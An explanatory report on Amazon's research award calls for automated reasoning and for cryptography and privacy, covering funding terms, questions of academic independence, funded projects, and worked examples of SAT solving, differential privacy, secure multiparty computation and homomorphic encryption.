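# Amazon Research Awards for Automated Reasoning, Cryptography and Privacy

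## What are the Amazon Research Awards, and how do these two calls work?

The Amazon Research Awards (ARA) programme gives money and cloud credits to researchers at universities and non-profit institutions. Amazon publishes calls for proposals, each on one theme. Academics submit short project descriptions, and an internal Amazon panel picks the winners. One call is on automated reasoning, which can be used to prove how systems behave. Another is on cryptography, which can be used to protect their data. The cryptography call also had "privacy" in its title for a time.

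*2019 Amazon Research Awards CFP launch announcement* (2019), published on Amazon's research website, Amazon Science, described that year's round as the fifth, which puts the first in 2015. It reported 18 funded projects in 2016, 49 in 2017 and 82 in 2018. At that time the programme funded topics related to machine learning. Of its eleven focus areas, which ranged from computer vision to online advertising, only "security, privacy, and abuse prevention" was close to the subjects of this report. In 2020, according to Amazon's FAQ for applicants, the company merged ARA with the Machine Learning Research Awards run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business.

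Automated reasoning is the use of software to prove or refute statements about a system by mathematical logic. Testing runs a program on some inputs, while a proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to try. Amazon Science's *AWS Automated Reasoning call for proposals* (2021) gives the example of cloud settings, where logic can find misconfigurations that people had missed "or show their absence". Ordinary testing can show their absence only if the tester can try every case.

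Proving that a system behaves correctly requires a formal specification, which is an exact logical statement of what the system must or must not do. "Keep the customer's files private" is too vague because it doesn't say which files or who must be kept from reading them. "No request from an account outside this list can read a file in this folder" is much closer to a specification, and an engineer could turn it into a formula.

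Cryptography is the mathematics of protecting information from people who would read, alter or forge it. Amazon Science's *AWS Cryptography call for proposals* (2025) refers to data "in use, in transit, and at rest", meaning while a computer is working on them, while they cross a network, and while they are stored on a disk. Privacy is a related problem, because even a correct and openly published statistic can reveal something about one of the people whose data it is based on. The two calls overlap because the cryptography call also offers funding for proofs that cryptographic code contains no mistakes.

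### From proposal to gift

The fall 2025 cryptography call accepted submissions from October 1 to November 12. It offered up to $80,000 in cash, up to $40,000 in AWS promotional credits (prepaid use of Amazon's cloud) and training sessions with Amazon's scientists and engineers. The University of Manitoba's undated funding notice, *Automated Reasoning*, lists the same cash and credit maximums for the automated reasoning call. Amazon expects the cash to mostly support one or two graduate students, or one postdoctoral researcher, for a year, with some left for travel and equipment.

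According to the FAQ as of April 2024, one faculty member submits the proposal and supervises the student or postdoc whom the award will pay. Each faculty member may submit one proposal per deadline and enter it in two calls, and it may be considered under another call if it fits better there. Applicants who know someone at Amazon can name that person as a contact, but don't have to. The proposal must not contain confidential information, and Amazon "reserves the right to implement similar ideas in the future" without owing the applicant anything.

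Amazon's *ARA Proposal Template* (2020) allowed five pages for the significance of the work, the technical approach, the expected results with a timetable, and a justification of the funds. References, a CV and a summary of any Amazon funding in the previous three years went into appendices. Automated reasoning proposals may be shorter. In *Grants* (2025), a notice on the forum of the proof language Lean, Grundy gave their length as "only a couple of pages".

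Applicants to each call also answer questions specific to it. In 2025, cryptography applicants had to say whether their work was theory or application, what its current applications were, how Amazon might use it, what assumptions it made, and what could undermine trust in the results. Anyone proposing to build a software tool also had to state its licence, how many active contributors it had, and whether its code had changed in the past three months. The fall 2021 automated reasoning call had nearly the same list, but applicants had to say more specifically what might invalidate the result even if the technique was sound. That question suits automated reasoning especially well, because a correct proof can still rest on a false assumption about the hardware or the compiler.

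An internal panel then reads the proposals and sets the size of each award. Amazon promises an answer in about three months in its FAQ, but it scheduled the fall 2025 cryptography decision letters for March 2026, which is closer to four. Amazon doesn't give unsuccessful applicants detailed reasons, citing the number of proposals.

Amazon gives the winner's institution an unrestricted gift, meaning money without a contract for specified results. Amazon "retains no intellectual property rights to the resulting work", according to the programme's standing page, Amazon Science's *Call for proposals*. The budget may not include administrative overhead, the percentage universities usually add to a grant for their general running costs.

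Some universities still take a share of the award. University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards* (2026), a guidance sheet for its faculty, reminds applicants to budget for the university's required gift assessment while staying under Amazon's cap. A Washington researcher who wins the maximum therefore has less than $80,000 to spend on research. The university also asks winners not to sign Amazon's gift letter, because a university signatory has to review it first.

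Once the award is public, the project gets a research contact, an Amazon employee who offers consultation and advice. In 2019 Amazon Science also said that this person "monitors the project's progress", but the current description omits this. Recipients tell ARA about papers, talks, code and data releases, and social media posts that draw on the work, and they report on the project's status through surveys or short updates. The 2021 terms said that recipients "should" acknowledge Amazon's support where reasonable, but by 2025 "should" had become "may". Amazon does not extend an award, but the researcher can apply again.

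### The calls since 2021

The automated reasoning call came first, with one round due for decisions in early 2021 and another that fall. Amazon Science's *AWS Automated Reasoning call for proposals*, the earlier of the two, was about cloud security and finding misconfigurations. The fall version kept the seven research topics word for word but widened the purpose to include availability, robustness and proving "that protocols and programs work as intended". The call returned in fall 2022 under the motto "Systems assurance by mathematical proof". The Manitoba notice, which has the higher credit ceiling of the later calls, also lists analysing the output of generative AI as a purpose, which the 2021 calls did not.

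A funding notice from Caltech lists a second call in fall 2023, titled "AWS Cryptography and Privacy". By fall 2024, when Amazon (2024) invited proposals in five research areas, the title was just "AWS Cryptography", and it stayed that way in 2025. The call still covered privacy in 2025, when its topics included differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data.

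Neither title appeared in spring 2026. The University of Washington's sheet lists seven calls for that cycle, including agentic AI, robotics and two for work on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Another was "Amazon Security". Technion's *Amazon* (2026) gives its motto as "Setting the standard for security at Amazon", which is the cryptography call's 2025 motto with one word changed. The similarity might mean that the security call welcomed cryptographers, but it is weak evidence. Both calls have run mostly in the fall, so their absence in spring is little reason to think Amazon has lost interest.

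The latest cycle took submissions from October 1 to November 11, 2026, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon Research Awards opens Fall 2026 call for proposals* (2026). If Amazon keeps to its usual timing, applicants will get decisions in early 2027.

### How much money is this?

The automated reasoning and cryptography calls made up well over half of the fall 2025 awards, whichever published total is used. Amazon Science's *Fall 2025 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* lists 23 people under automated reasoning and 18 under cryptography. Most of the other recipients, 22 people, are listed under agentic AI. The May copy of the announcement in University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* (2026) gives a total of 68 recipients. Amazon's page now gives 70, although its tables contain 71 names.

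Some of the 41 people share a project. One pair does so in automated reasoning and two pairs do in cryptography, which leaves 22 projects and 16 projects, or 38 together. Amazon did not publish individual amounts with the list, but the $80,000 cap gives a ceiling:

- 38 projects × $80,000 = $3.04 million
- 41 recipients × $80,000 = $3.28 million

So the cash came to at most $3.0 to $3.3 million. The lower maximum is more likely, because a shared project is probably one proposal with one budget. The actual total may well be smaller, because the panel can set an award below the cap, and UCF's *Call for proposals* (2025), a notice from the University of Central Florida, lists the typical cash maximum across that cycle's calls as $70,000 to $80,000. Credits for computing services that Amazon sells could add another $1.5 to $1.6 million.

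The maximum cash award, which pays students, is $80,000, the same as in 2019. The credits, which researchers can spend only on Amazon's cloud, have doubled since then from $20,000 to $40,000.

### How independent is the research?

Recipients have few formal obligations to Amazon. They can publish what they find, Amazon encourages them to release their code under open-source licences, and the company has no claim on the intellectual property. Any doubt about their independence therefore has to be about how Amazon chooses whom to fund.

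The published criteria are not quite consistent. In the fall 2021 automated reasoning call, Amazon said it would judge proposals on their scientific quality and their potential impact on the research community. In the 2025 cryptography call, it said it would base decisions on "potential impact to Amazon" and on the development of the scientific community in cryptography, including the number and diversity of its students. Yet when Amazon announced the winners of that cycle, it described a review for scientific quality and for impact on "the research community and society", and did not mention impact on Amazon. In both calls, Amazon asked applicants what it could do with their work. Since the panel is internal and gives no detailed reasons, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the answer had.

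*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, makes the general case against this kind of funding, comparing large technology firms with the tobacco industry and its funding of science. It argues that a firm that pays for academic research can gain a reputation for social responsibility, some sway over universities' decisions, influence on which questions scientists study, and a list of sympathetic academics, none of which requires the firm to dictate findings.

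ARA's history shows how the last of these can come about. By 2019, three past recipients had joined Amazon Scholars, a closer partnership with the company's researchers, and a fourth had become a full-time director at Amazon Robotics. Five roboticists won awards in both 2017 and 2018. Amazon Science reported this with some pride, and none of it is improper. But a researcher whose student has funding for one year, and who hopes for a second, has a reason to stay on good terms with the funder.

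Openness is a strong reply in these two fields. If an award pays for a faster solver and the researchers publish the code, a rival cloud company can use it as freely as Amazon can. The results are also unusually easy for outsiders to check. Whether a machine-checked proof passes or an attack on a cipher works doesn't depend on who funded it. The tobacco comparison is much weaker here because it draws on research that depended heavily on how experts weighed uncertain evidence. Abdalla and Abdalla worried most about academics who advise governments on AI policy, which is very different work from designing a better algorithm for multiplying encrypted numbers.

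The reply does not address how research questions are chosen, since open publication does not affect which projects get a student. The 2025 cryptography topics are broad enough to include attacks on standard algorithms and basic research on whether anyone can build a quantum computer that breaks today's encryption. Neither looks like disguised product development. Still, no listed topic is an outside examination of Amazon's own services, and the programme's rules give recipients only those Amazon datasets that are already public. A researcher who wanted to test the company's claims about its cloud would probably need other funding.

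## What does the automated reasoning call fund?

The automated reasoning call funds research on the kinds of tools that Amazon's engineers use. Some projects improve solvers, the programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. Others improve program verifiers, which prove that code meets its specification, often by using a solver. Many of the newest projects combine these tools with language models.

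### Amazon's automated reasoning group

Byron Cook, a vice president at AWS who also works at University College London, founded Amazon's automated reasoning group in the mid-2010s. He came from Microsoft Research, where he had worked on proving that programs eventually stop. Much of the group's early work was about security. Cloud customers decide who may read each file and which machines may connect to one another, and one mistake in those settings can expose private data to the internet.

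AWS's *AI/ML for security*, a guide for customers, uses the term "provable security" for software that proves that access policies and network layouts contain no such mistakes. It also calls automated reasoning "a specific discipline of AI", although these tools apply fixed logical rules and don't need to learn from data.

The clearest example of automated reasoning among AWS's services is IAM Access Analyzer, which warns customers when outsiders can reach their data. AWS has also applied the proof language Lean to Cedar, its language for writing permissions, and it now sells a tool that uses logic to check language models' answers.

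### How a solver checks an access policy

Suppose a company keeps reports in Amazon's cloud. Its policy allows a request to read them if the request comes from network A or the user is "auditor". The company's requirement is that all reading comes from network A. A solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a request that the policy allows and the requirement forbids:

(network = A **or** user = "auditor") **and not** (network = A)

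The last part is true only if the network isn't A. That rules out the first option in the brackets, so the user has to be "auditor". The solver then picks a network other than A and returns an answer such as "the auditor on network B". The engineer gets an example of a request that breaks the rule, which is more useful than a general warning.

Now replace "or" with "and" in the policy:

(network = A **and** user = "auditor") **and not** (network = A)

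No such request exists, because the network would have to be both A and not A. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the requirement holds for every possible request, including requests from future users. The result doesn't prove that the new policy is good. The policy now shuts out everyone on network A except the auditor, and a policy that refused all requests would pass the same check.

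This example needs only a SAT solver, which handles statements that are either true or false (SAT is short for "satisfiability"). If *p* stands for "network = A" and *q* for "user = auditor", the first formula is (*p* or *q*) and not *p*. Industrial formulas can have millions of variables, and *n* variables have 2ⁿ combinations of values, so trying them all is impractical. A modern solver picks a value for a variable, works out what follows, and repeats this until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it traces which choices caused the problem and adds a condition that rules them out, such as "*p* and *q* are never both true". This condition, called a learned clause, lets the solver skip every other part of the search where the same contradiction would occur.

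A SAT solver treats *p* and *q* only as variables that can be true or false. If *p* were "the file name begins with hr/" and *q* were "the file name begins with public/", it might set both to true, although no file name can begin with both. An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") has an extra component for reasoning about text, which rejects this combination and adds a clause to rule it out. Other components handle numbers or data structures such as arrays.

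IAM Access Analyzer runs on Zelkova, Amazon's engine for translating access policies into SMT formulas. According to AWS's documentation, the service analyses the policies on resources such as storage buckets and generates a finding for each resource that the customer shares with an outsider. The customer then decides whether the sharing was intentional. Customers don't have to write a requirement in logic, because Amazon supplies a standard one.

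*A Billion SMT Queries a Day*, a 2022 paper by Neha Rungta of AWS, says Amazon made Zelkova usable for all its customers partly by removing the need for specifications. The number of queries had grown to a billion a day, from about a thousand a day five years earlier. At that volume, even a slightly faster solver saves a lot of computing, which is a good reason for Amazon to pay for solver research.

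### From cloud security to generative AI

The 2021 calls had the motto "Security assurance, backed by mathematical proof" and covered broad topics such as theorem proving and better SAT and SMT solvers. Amazon Science's *Automated Reasoning call for proposals* (2022) dropped "security" from the motto, added privacy and named Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny began at Microsoft Research, and Amazon now helps develop it.

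Amazon Science's *Automated Reasoning call for proposals* (2024) lists seventeen topics, some of them narrow, such as verification of randomised algorithms. Two are about generative AI, which researchers could improve with automated reasoning or use in combination with it. The fall 2025 call also covered analysis of AI output. According to the University of Manitoba's notice, Amazon increasingly offers its uses of automated reasoning as features that customers can see.

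The move to AI output is a substantial change because a paragraph from a language model has no exact meaning. Somebody or something has to translate it before a solver can check it, whereas a program can turn an access policy into a formula because the policy's meaning is already exact.

Amazon said in 2024 that it would judge proposals by their potential impact on automated reasoning research and by how they developed the field's scientific community. The criteria did not include impact on Amazon. Company staff can also encourage particular work. In fall 2025 Grundy, who works at Amazon, told Lean users that proposals for CSLib, a planned library of computer science in Lean, were "very much in scope". Several people who hold positions at Amazon, including Grundy, help to run CSLib. The library is open to everyone, but Grundy's comment was a fairly direct way for a funder to point academics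 at a project it cares about.

### The fall 2025 projects

The table lists 12 of the 22 projects in the latest announced round to show the range of work funded. It simplifies the wording of the titles Amazon Science published.

| Problem | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers | Dominik Schreiber, Karlsruhe | Cheaper SAT solving across many machines |
| | Katalin Fazekas, TU Wien | How SMT solvers pass their questions to SAT solvers |
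| | Maria Paola Bonacina, Verona | Data structures and quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") in CDSAT, a method for combining theories |
| | Jason Cong, UCLA | Accelerators for SAT solving |
| Program verifiers | Nickolai Zeldovich, MIT | Verified distributed systems in the language Rust |
| | Ilya Sergey, National University of Singapore | Linear types for a verifier with several modes |
| | Azalea Raad, Imperial College London | Tools for symbolic execution, formalised in Lean |
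| | Jonathan Aldrich, Carnegie Mellon | A visual debugger for program verification |
| Language models with formal tools | Lucas Cordeiro, Manchester | Language models combined with the verifier ESBMC |
| | Tyler Josephson, Maryland Baltimore County | Translating scientific computing into Lean |
| | Xuezhou Zhang, Boston University | Translation into and out of formal language |
| | Armando Solar-Lezama, MIT | Descriptions of software libraries, generated by language models |

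Schreiber's project aims to reduce wasted computing resources in SAT solving. Many machines can work on one formula at once and share the clauses they learn, but machines take time to start, and one that joins late has none of the clauses the others have learned. SAtRes' *Amazon Research Award for Resource-Efficient SAT in HPC & Clouds* (2026), a notice from Schreiber's research group, describes two remedies. A solver thread could write its state to disk so that it can resume later or move to another machine. The system could also cache the most important learned clauses and send them to machines that join late.

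Users also want proofs, which complicates the reuse of cached clauses. Anyone can check a solution by putting it into the formula, but a claim that no solution exists needs a chain of steps that an independent program can follow. A cached clause is a step that another machine derived, perhaps hours earlier, and the checker must still be able to trace it. Schreiber therefore plans to combine the savings from caching with proof checking on a large scale. Fazekas, who collaborates with Schreiber, works on a related problem. An SMT solver often sends its SAT solver a series of closely related queries, and starting afresh each time would be wasteful.

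Zeldovich's project uses Verus, a verifier for Rust that Lattuada, Hance and colleagues built on an SMT solver (*Verus*, 2023). Programmers write their specifications and proofs in Rust. Rust's compiler ensures that each piece of data has one owner at a time. Verus applies the same rule to "ghost" data, which exist only for the proof and are absent when the program runs.

This could be very useful for a distributed system, where several computers act as one service while messages arrive late and machines crash. For example, a proof could represent the right to change a database as a ghost token that nobody can copy, so two machines never hold the right at once. The word "monotonic" in Zeldovich's title probably refers to facts that stay true once they become true, such as "this payment has gone through". A machine can rely on such a fact even if the message about it arrives late. The project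 is about implementations, meaning the code that runs. A proof about a design can miss mistakes that programmers make when they turn the design into code.

Six of the 22 titles mention language models, and two more concern autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary language or mathematics into formal statements. In Solar-Lezama's project, a language model describes library functions for a static analyser, which examines a program without running it. The analyser needs a short description of each function, such as "returns the same items in ascending order", because most programs call libraries whose code may be huge or unavailable. Tests compare the model's descriptions with how the library behaves.

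A wrong description could lead the analyser to approve a faulty program. Testing makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the result is weaker than a proof about the library's real code. Whether a language model's mistakes can cause this kind of harm depends on where in the process the model is used, and one of the previous year's awards is an example of a safer use.

### Why don't more programmers use Dafny?

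Alexandra Mendes of the University of Porto won a fall 2024 award for "Overcoming Barriers to the Adoption of Verification-Aware Languages", a project that focuses on Dafny (Software Reliability Lab, 2025). In such a language, the programmer writes the specification next to the code, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. The proof often fails even though the code is correct, so the programmer has to add helper assertions, which are intermediate facts that help the verifier complete the proof.

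*What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira, 2025) draws on 1,420 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and a survey of 31 users. Installing the tools caused little trouble, but 64.5% of respondents had difficulty designing a proof strategy that the verifier would accept. Asked an open-ended question about other problems, respondents most often mentioned slow tools and poor error messages, seven times each. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023), which describes writing verified versions of well-known algorithms, similarly found that the extra proof code could take a lot of work and that the amount of work was hard to predict.

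The survey is small, and just over half the respondents were under 25. More importantly, its respondents had used these languages, so it is better evidence about why verification is hard for people who try it than about why most programmers never try. The team began gathering material in late 2023, well before the award, so the study probably helped lead to Mendes's proposal.

With support from the award, Silva, Martins and Mendes (2025) built DAISY, a tool intended to generate helper assertions automatically. It first identifies where an assertion might be missing, using the verifier's error messages, a language model's suggestions, or both. The model then writes up to ten candidates for each place, and Dafny tests them. The tool never changes the code or its specification.

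One example in the paper searches the sorted list 1, 2, 2, 5, 10, 10, 10, 23 for the number 10. Counting from zero, the tens start at position 4 and end just before position 7. Dafny could not prove this from the search method's specification. DAISY added two facts, that a 10 occurs in the range found and that any item right after the range is larger than 10. The proof succeeded with both facts and failed if either was removed. The human author's hints instead listed the values at positions 4 to 7.

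For the main experiment, the researchers took programs that Dafny could verify and deleted assertions until the proofs failed. This gave them 448 test cases: 236 with one assertion missing, 184 with two and 28 with all of them missing. The best version of DAISY used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and both ways of choosing a place.

| Missing assertions | DAISY chooses the places | Researchers supply the original places |
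|---|---|---|
| One | 86.0% | 91.1% |
| Two | 35.9% | 65.2% |
| All (at least three) | 21.4% | 50.0% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 77.9% |

If two missing assertions were independent problems, the success rate would be about 0.86 × 0.86, or 74%. The actual rate was less than half of that. Silva and colleagues suggest that the assertions often depend on each other, and note that the tool tested only some of the possible pairs. Judging by the right-hand column, finding where to put the assertions seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

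These figures are limited because the researchers ran each version only once, and the model may have been trained on some of the programs. Restoring assertions deleted from a finished proof is also easier than real work, where the code itself may be wrong and no hint can help. Newer models would probably score higher on the same test.

The design is sound regardless of the score because Dafny has to prove each helper assertion before relying on it. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a false statement pass. There is no such check for mistaken library descriptions.

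### What did the awards pay for?

Amazon was one of several funders of DAISY. Mendes and Silva also had Portuguese public funding, and Martins had support from the US National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA. *ProofPulse* (2026), which presents an interactive tool for analysing how much a Dafny proof covers, acknowledges the same award and most of the same other funders. The acknowledgments do not give each funder's share.

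The credits can matter as much as the cash. *ProofCoder* (2026), on automated software verification, acknowledges a fall 2024 Amazon award that "enabled the experiments" through access to Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The paper's other support came from Portugal and the European Union.

Amazon's own verification work is separate from the call. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook, Delmas and colleagues, describes what they believe is the largest verification campaign so far for a software library. Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors, but the standard library contains a lot of "unsafe" code, which programmers had relied on testing to check. Eight of the twelve authors list AWS as an employer, and the others come from universities and the Rust Foundation.

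Verus is harder to classify because outsiders invented it, but Amazon applied it to its own product. In 2023, its developers listed affiliations with universities, VMware and Microsoft, but not Amazon. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) reports that Amazon now uses the tool to prove critical Rust code correct. That code includes key components of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart when they share a server.

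An Amazon award did support one of those outsiders. Hance (2024), a doctoral thesis by one of Verus's main authors, lists a fall 2022 Amazon Research Award among its funders, alongside the National Science Foundation, Google, Intel, VMware and others, but does not state which call the award came from. Awards from a fall round usually arrive the following spring, and the Verus paper was already out by March 2023, so the money is very unlikely to have paid for the original tool. It may well have supported later work on it. Amazon has since made an award to Zeldovich for a project that builds on Verus, explicitly under the automated reasoning call.

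## What does the cryptography and privacy call fund?

The cryptography call funds research on the mathematics that protects data and on the code that implements it. Judging by their titles, five of the 16 projects in the fall 2025 round are about secure computation, which calculates a result from data that stay hidden. Others deal with quantum computers, watermarks for AI text and password protection. Amazon's announcement gives titles but no abstracts, so some of the project details below are inferences.

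### What Amazon asked for

The fall 2025 call, published by Amazon Science, divides 18 topics into three parts. "Primitives and protocols" covers the design of primitives, which are basic components such as ciphers, and of protocols, which combine several primitives to do things like set up a secure connection to a website. Amazon wanted proofs that primitives are secure, as well as cryptanalysis, the attempt to break them. "Implementation, verification, and open source" covers code, proofs that the code is correct, and hardware that speeds it up. "Theory and novel applications" is the longest part, with topics from quantum computing to tools for computing on encrypted data.

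Two years earlier, Amazon Science's *AWS Cryptography and Privacy Call for Proposals* (2023) promised "the best computing services for privacy" and mentioned developing the scientific community in cryptography and privacy. The 2025 call omitted both mentions of privacy, along with "Provable privacy", a topic that the 2023 call listed without explanation.

But the number of privacy topics grew. In 2023, about five of the 15 topics concerned ways to use data without exposing them. In 2025, about nine of 18 did, including differential privacy, which the 2023 text did not mention despite its title. Amazon also made more awards under the shorter title. Amazon Science's *105 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* lists eight recipients for this call in the 2023 round, and its *75 Amazon Research Award recipients announced* lists 13 for 2024. Amazon named 18 for 2025.

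None of the 2025 cryptography award titles mentions differential privacy, although Amazon had asked for research on it. Salil Vadhan won an award for work on the subject under the automated reasoning call, and Raman Arora won one under the agentic AI call for work on differential privacy among several parties. The absence from the cryptography awards may only reflect which calls researchers applied to.

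### Differential privacy and its budget

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. If the count rises from 100 to 101 when one new patient arrives, anyone who knows about the arrival can work out that patient's diagnosis. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to published results.

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006. Let *M* be a procedure that computes a noisy answer, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one person. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

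P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Here exp(ε) is 2.718... raised to the power ε (epsilon). Adding or removing one person can therefore change the probability of any output by at most this factor. If ε is 0, the factor is 1, and the output is useless because it reveals nothing about anybody.

For a count, the hospital can add Laplace noise, whose values become exponentially less likely the further they are from zero. With a scale of 1/ε, the likelihood of publishing *y* is proportional to exp(−ε|*y* − 100|) without the new patient and exp(−ε|*y* − 101|) with the patient. The distances from *y* to 100 and to 101 differ by at most 1, so the likelihoods differ by at most a factor of exp(ε), as the definition requires. If one person could change the answer by 50, the hospital would need 50 times as much noise.

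The same factor limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose the attacker starts with even odds that the patient is in the count. The published number can raise those odds to at most exp(ε) to 1. For ε = 1, that is about 2.718 to 1, or a 73% probability.

| ε | The noise is within this range 95% of the time | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
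| 0.1 | ±30 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | ±3 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 | ±0.3 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 10, rounding the noisy published figure gives the true count more than 99% of the time. The ε values of separate answers also add up, so ten answers with ε = 1 can reveal as much as one answer with ε = 10. This is why people speak of a privacy budget. In AWS Clean Rooms, a service that lets companies analyse their data together, the customer sets the budget in advance. AWS describes it as a "common, finite resource".

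For the count in the table, ε = 10 is nearly worthless, because an attacker who knows everyone else's diagnosis can reach 99.995% certainty. It is less clear how little protection ε = 10 gives in machine learning. The usual way to train a model privately is to limit how strongly each training example can change the model at each step, and then to add noise. Amazon Science's *Differential privacy for deep learning at GPT scale* describes an improvement in which the software rescales every example's contribution, so engineers no longer have to choose the limit by hand. Training takes thousands of steps, each of which uses some of the privacy budget, so the total ε can easily reach a value at which the formula guarantees very little.

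Yet the standard calculation assumes an attacker who sees every step of training, while a real one usually sees only the finished model. Such an attacker may try to find out whether a person's record was in the training data, or to reconstruct the record, and these attacks often succeed much less than the calculation allows. This is why Amazon asked for research on what different budgets guarantee against "specific classes of ML attacks". A company could then choose a budget based on the attacks it faces. Experiments alone can't establish these guarantees, because a better attack could later succeed where today's attacks fail.

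### Proving that private code is private

A program that adds noise to protect privacy can fail even when the theorem behind it is correct. Computers store decimals with limited precision, so some noisy answers are possible when the true count is 100 but impossible when it is 101. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that an attacker could use these differences to defeat common implementations of Laplace noise.

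SampCert, AWS's formally verified privacy library, avoids the problem by generating whole-number noise with exact arithmetic. Its developers wrote it in Lean and proved that the noise has the right distribution and that adding it gives the promised privacy. The proofs assume that the computer supplies truly random bits. AWS uses the resulting code in its own privacy services. One of the developers, Joseph Tassarotti of New York University, won a fall 2023 automated reasoning award for a way to compare programs that use randomness in Dafny. Privacy proofs need such a method to compare a program's behaviour with and without one person's data.

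Vadhan of Harvard won the fall 2025 award for "Translating Formal Proofs of Differential Privacy via LLMs". He helps lead OpenDP, an open-source privacy library whose contributors write mathematical proofs for its components. The project may turn such proofs into a form that a computer can check, though the title could also mean translating between proof languages.

Some researchers define privacy by comparing datasets in which one has an extra person, and others by comparing datasets in which one person's record has changed. A language model that confused the two when translating a theorem could produce a valid proof of the wrong guarantee. A proof checker would not catch this error, because it checks the steps of the proof and not whether the theorem was translated correctly.

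### Secure multiparty computation

Differential privacy limits what a result reveals, but someone still has to see the raw data to compute it. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) removes that need. The field goes back to a problem Andrew Yao posed in 1982: how can two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their wealth? Computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum, Yao's former student, recalled the problem in an interview with AWS.

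Sums are easier to compute than comparisons. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 20, 35 and 45 patients with a disease and want to learn only the total. Each hospital splits its number into three random shares that add up to it when only the last three digits of any sum are counted. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two hospitals.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
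| A's number, 20 | 612 | 905 | 503 |
| B's number, 35 | 140 | 388 | 507 |
| C's number, 45 | 871 | 256 | 918 |
| Sum | 623 | 549 | 928 |

Each hospital adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 2,100, and the last three digits give the total, 100. Hospital B has seen only one share of A's number, 905, and that share would be just as likely if A had 500 patients.

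If A and B work together, they can subtract their own numbers from 100 and learn C's. No protocol that reveals the exact total can prevent this. The hospitals could add noise to the total, which would combine MPC with differential privacy.

Multiplication takes more work. Before they start, the parties obtain shares of random numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, where *c* = *ab*. To multiply two hidden numbers *x* and *y*, they announce *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random because *a* and *b* are. Each party can then work out its share of

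*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

Each set of random numbers can be used for only one multiplication, so a large calculation needs a huge number of them. A pseudorandom correlation generator lets the parties expand short secret seeds into as many sets as they need, with little communication. Amazon listed these generators as a topic in 2025, and Geoffroy Couteau won an award to study them for threshold cryptography, in which several machines must cooperate to use a key. In 2024, Aayush Jain and Huijia Lin won an award for preparing MPC in this way among many parties.

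Rafail Ostrovsky of UCLA won a 2025 award for "Towards Low-Latency Maliciously Secure MPC for LLMs". MPC could let a person use a company's language model without showing the company the question or receiving a copy of the model. "Maliciously secure" means that the protocol withstands participants who cheat. The protocol in the hospital example doesn't, because C could announce a false sum without anyone noticing. "Low-latency" means that the wait is short. A model performs billions of multiplications for each word, and some of its other operations need many rounds of messages under MPC. If one word took 1,000 rounds of 50 milliseconds each, the user would wait 50 seconds for it.

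AWS already sells a simpler form of this technology. Its *data privacy* page describes a library for Clean Rooms that lets several companies compute a joint result while keeping their inputs private. The title of John Liagouris's award, "Pushing secure MPC beyond niche applications", suggests that secure MPC is still limited to niche uses.

### Fully homomorphic encryption

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), a customer sends encrypted data to one server, which computes on it without decrypting it. In one toy version, the secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit (0 or 1), the customer adds a small random even number, called noise, and a random multiple of 101. To decrypt, the customer divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

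Two encryptions of 1 might be 712 (1 + 4 + 707) and 411 (1 + 6 + 404). A server that doesn't know the key can multiply them to get 292,632. Dividing this by 101 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the customer correctly decrypts the product as 1. Adding encrypted numbers works too, and a computer can build any calculation from additions and multiplications of bits.

The remainders, 5 and 7, have multiplied to 35. If the server multiplies by 712 again, the remainder should be 5 × 35 = 175. But 175 is more than 101, so the customer gets 175 − 101 = 74 instead. Because 74 is even, the customer wrongly decrypts the result as 0. Real schemes use far larger numbers and different mathematics, but noise builds up in them in much the same way.

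The customer could remove the noise by decrypting the number and encrypting it again. Bootstrapping, which Craig Gentry introduced in 2009, lets the server do this without seeing the data. The customer gives the server an encrypted copy of the key, and the server performs the decryption as another encrypted calculation. The result is a new encryption of the same number, with a limited amount of noise. Decryption is a long calculation that the server has to repeat many times, so bootstrapping often takes most of the running time in deep calculations. This is why Amazon asked for better methods in both 2023 and 2025. Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan won a 2024 award for work on bootstrapping.

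Rachel Player of Royal Holloway, University of London, won a 2025 award for "New Approaches for the Linear Transform in BFV/BGV". BFV and BGV are FHE schemes that pack a list of whole numbers into one encrypted message, and a linear transform multiplies that list by a matrix. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a faster transform could help with private machine learning. Bootstrapping in these schemes also uses linear transforms, so the title fits either purpose. Dimitrios Skarlatos's 2024 award, "Scale-Out FHE LLMs on GPUs", was explicitly for language models.

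FHE's advantage for a cloud company is that the customer needs only one server and can go offline while the server works. MPC usually needs much less computing but more communication, and it requires parties that the customer trusts not to collude. With either technique, the model's answer could still repeat something private from its training data.

### Watermarks, unlearning and "AI safety"

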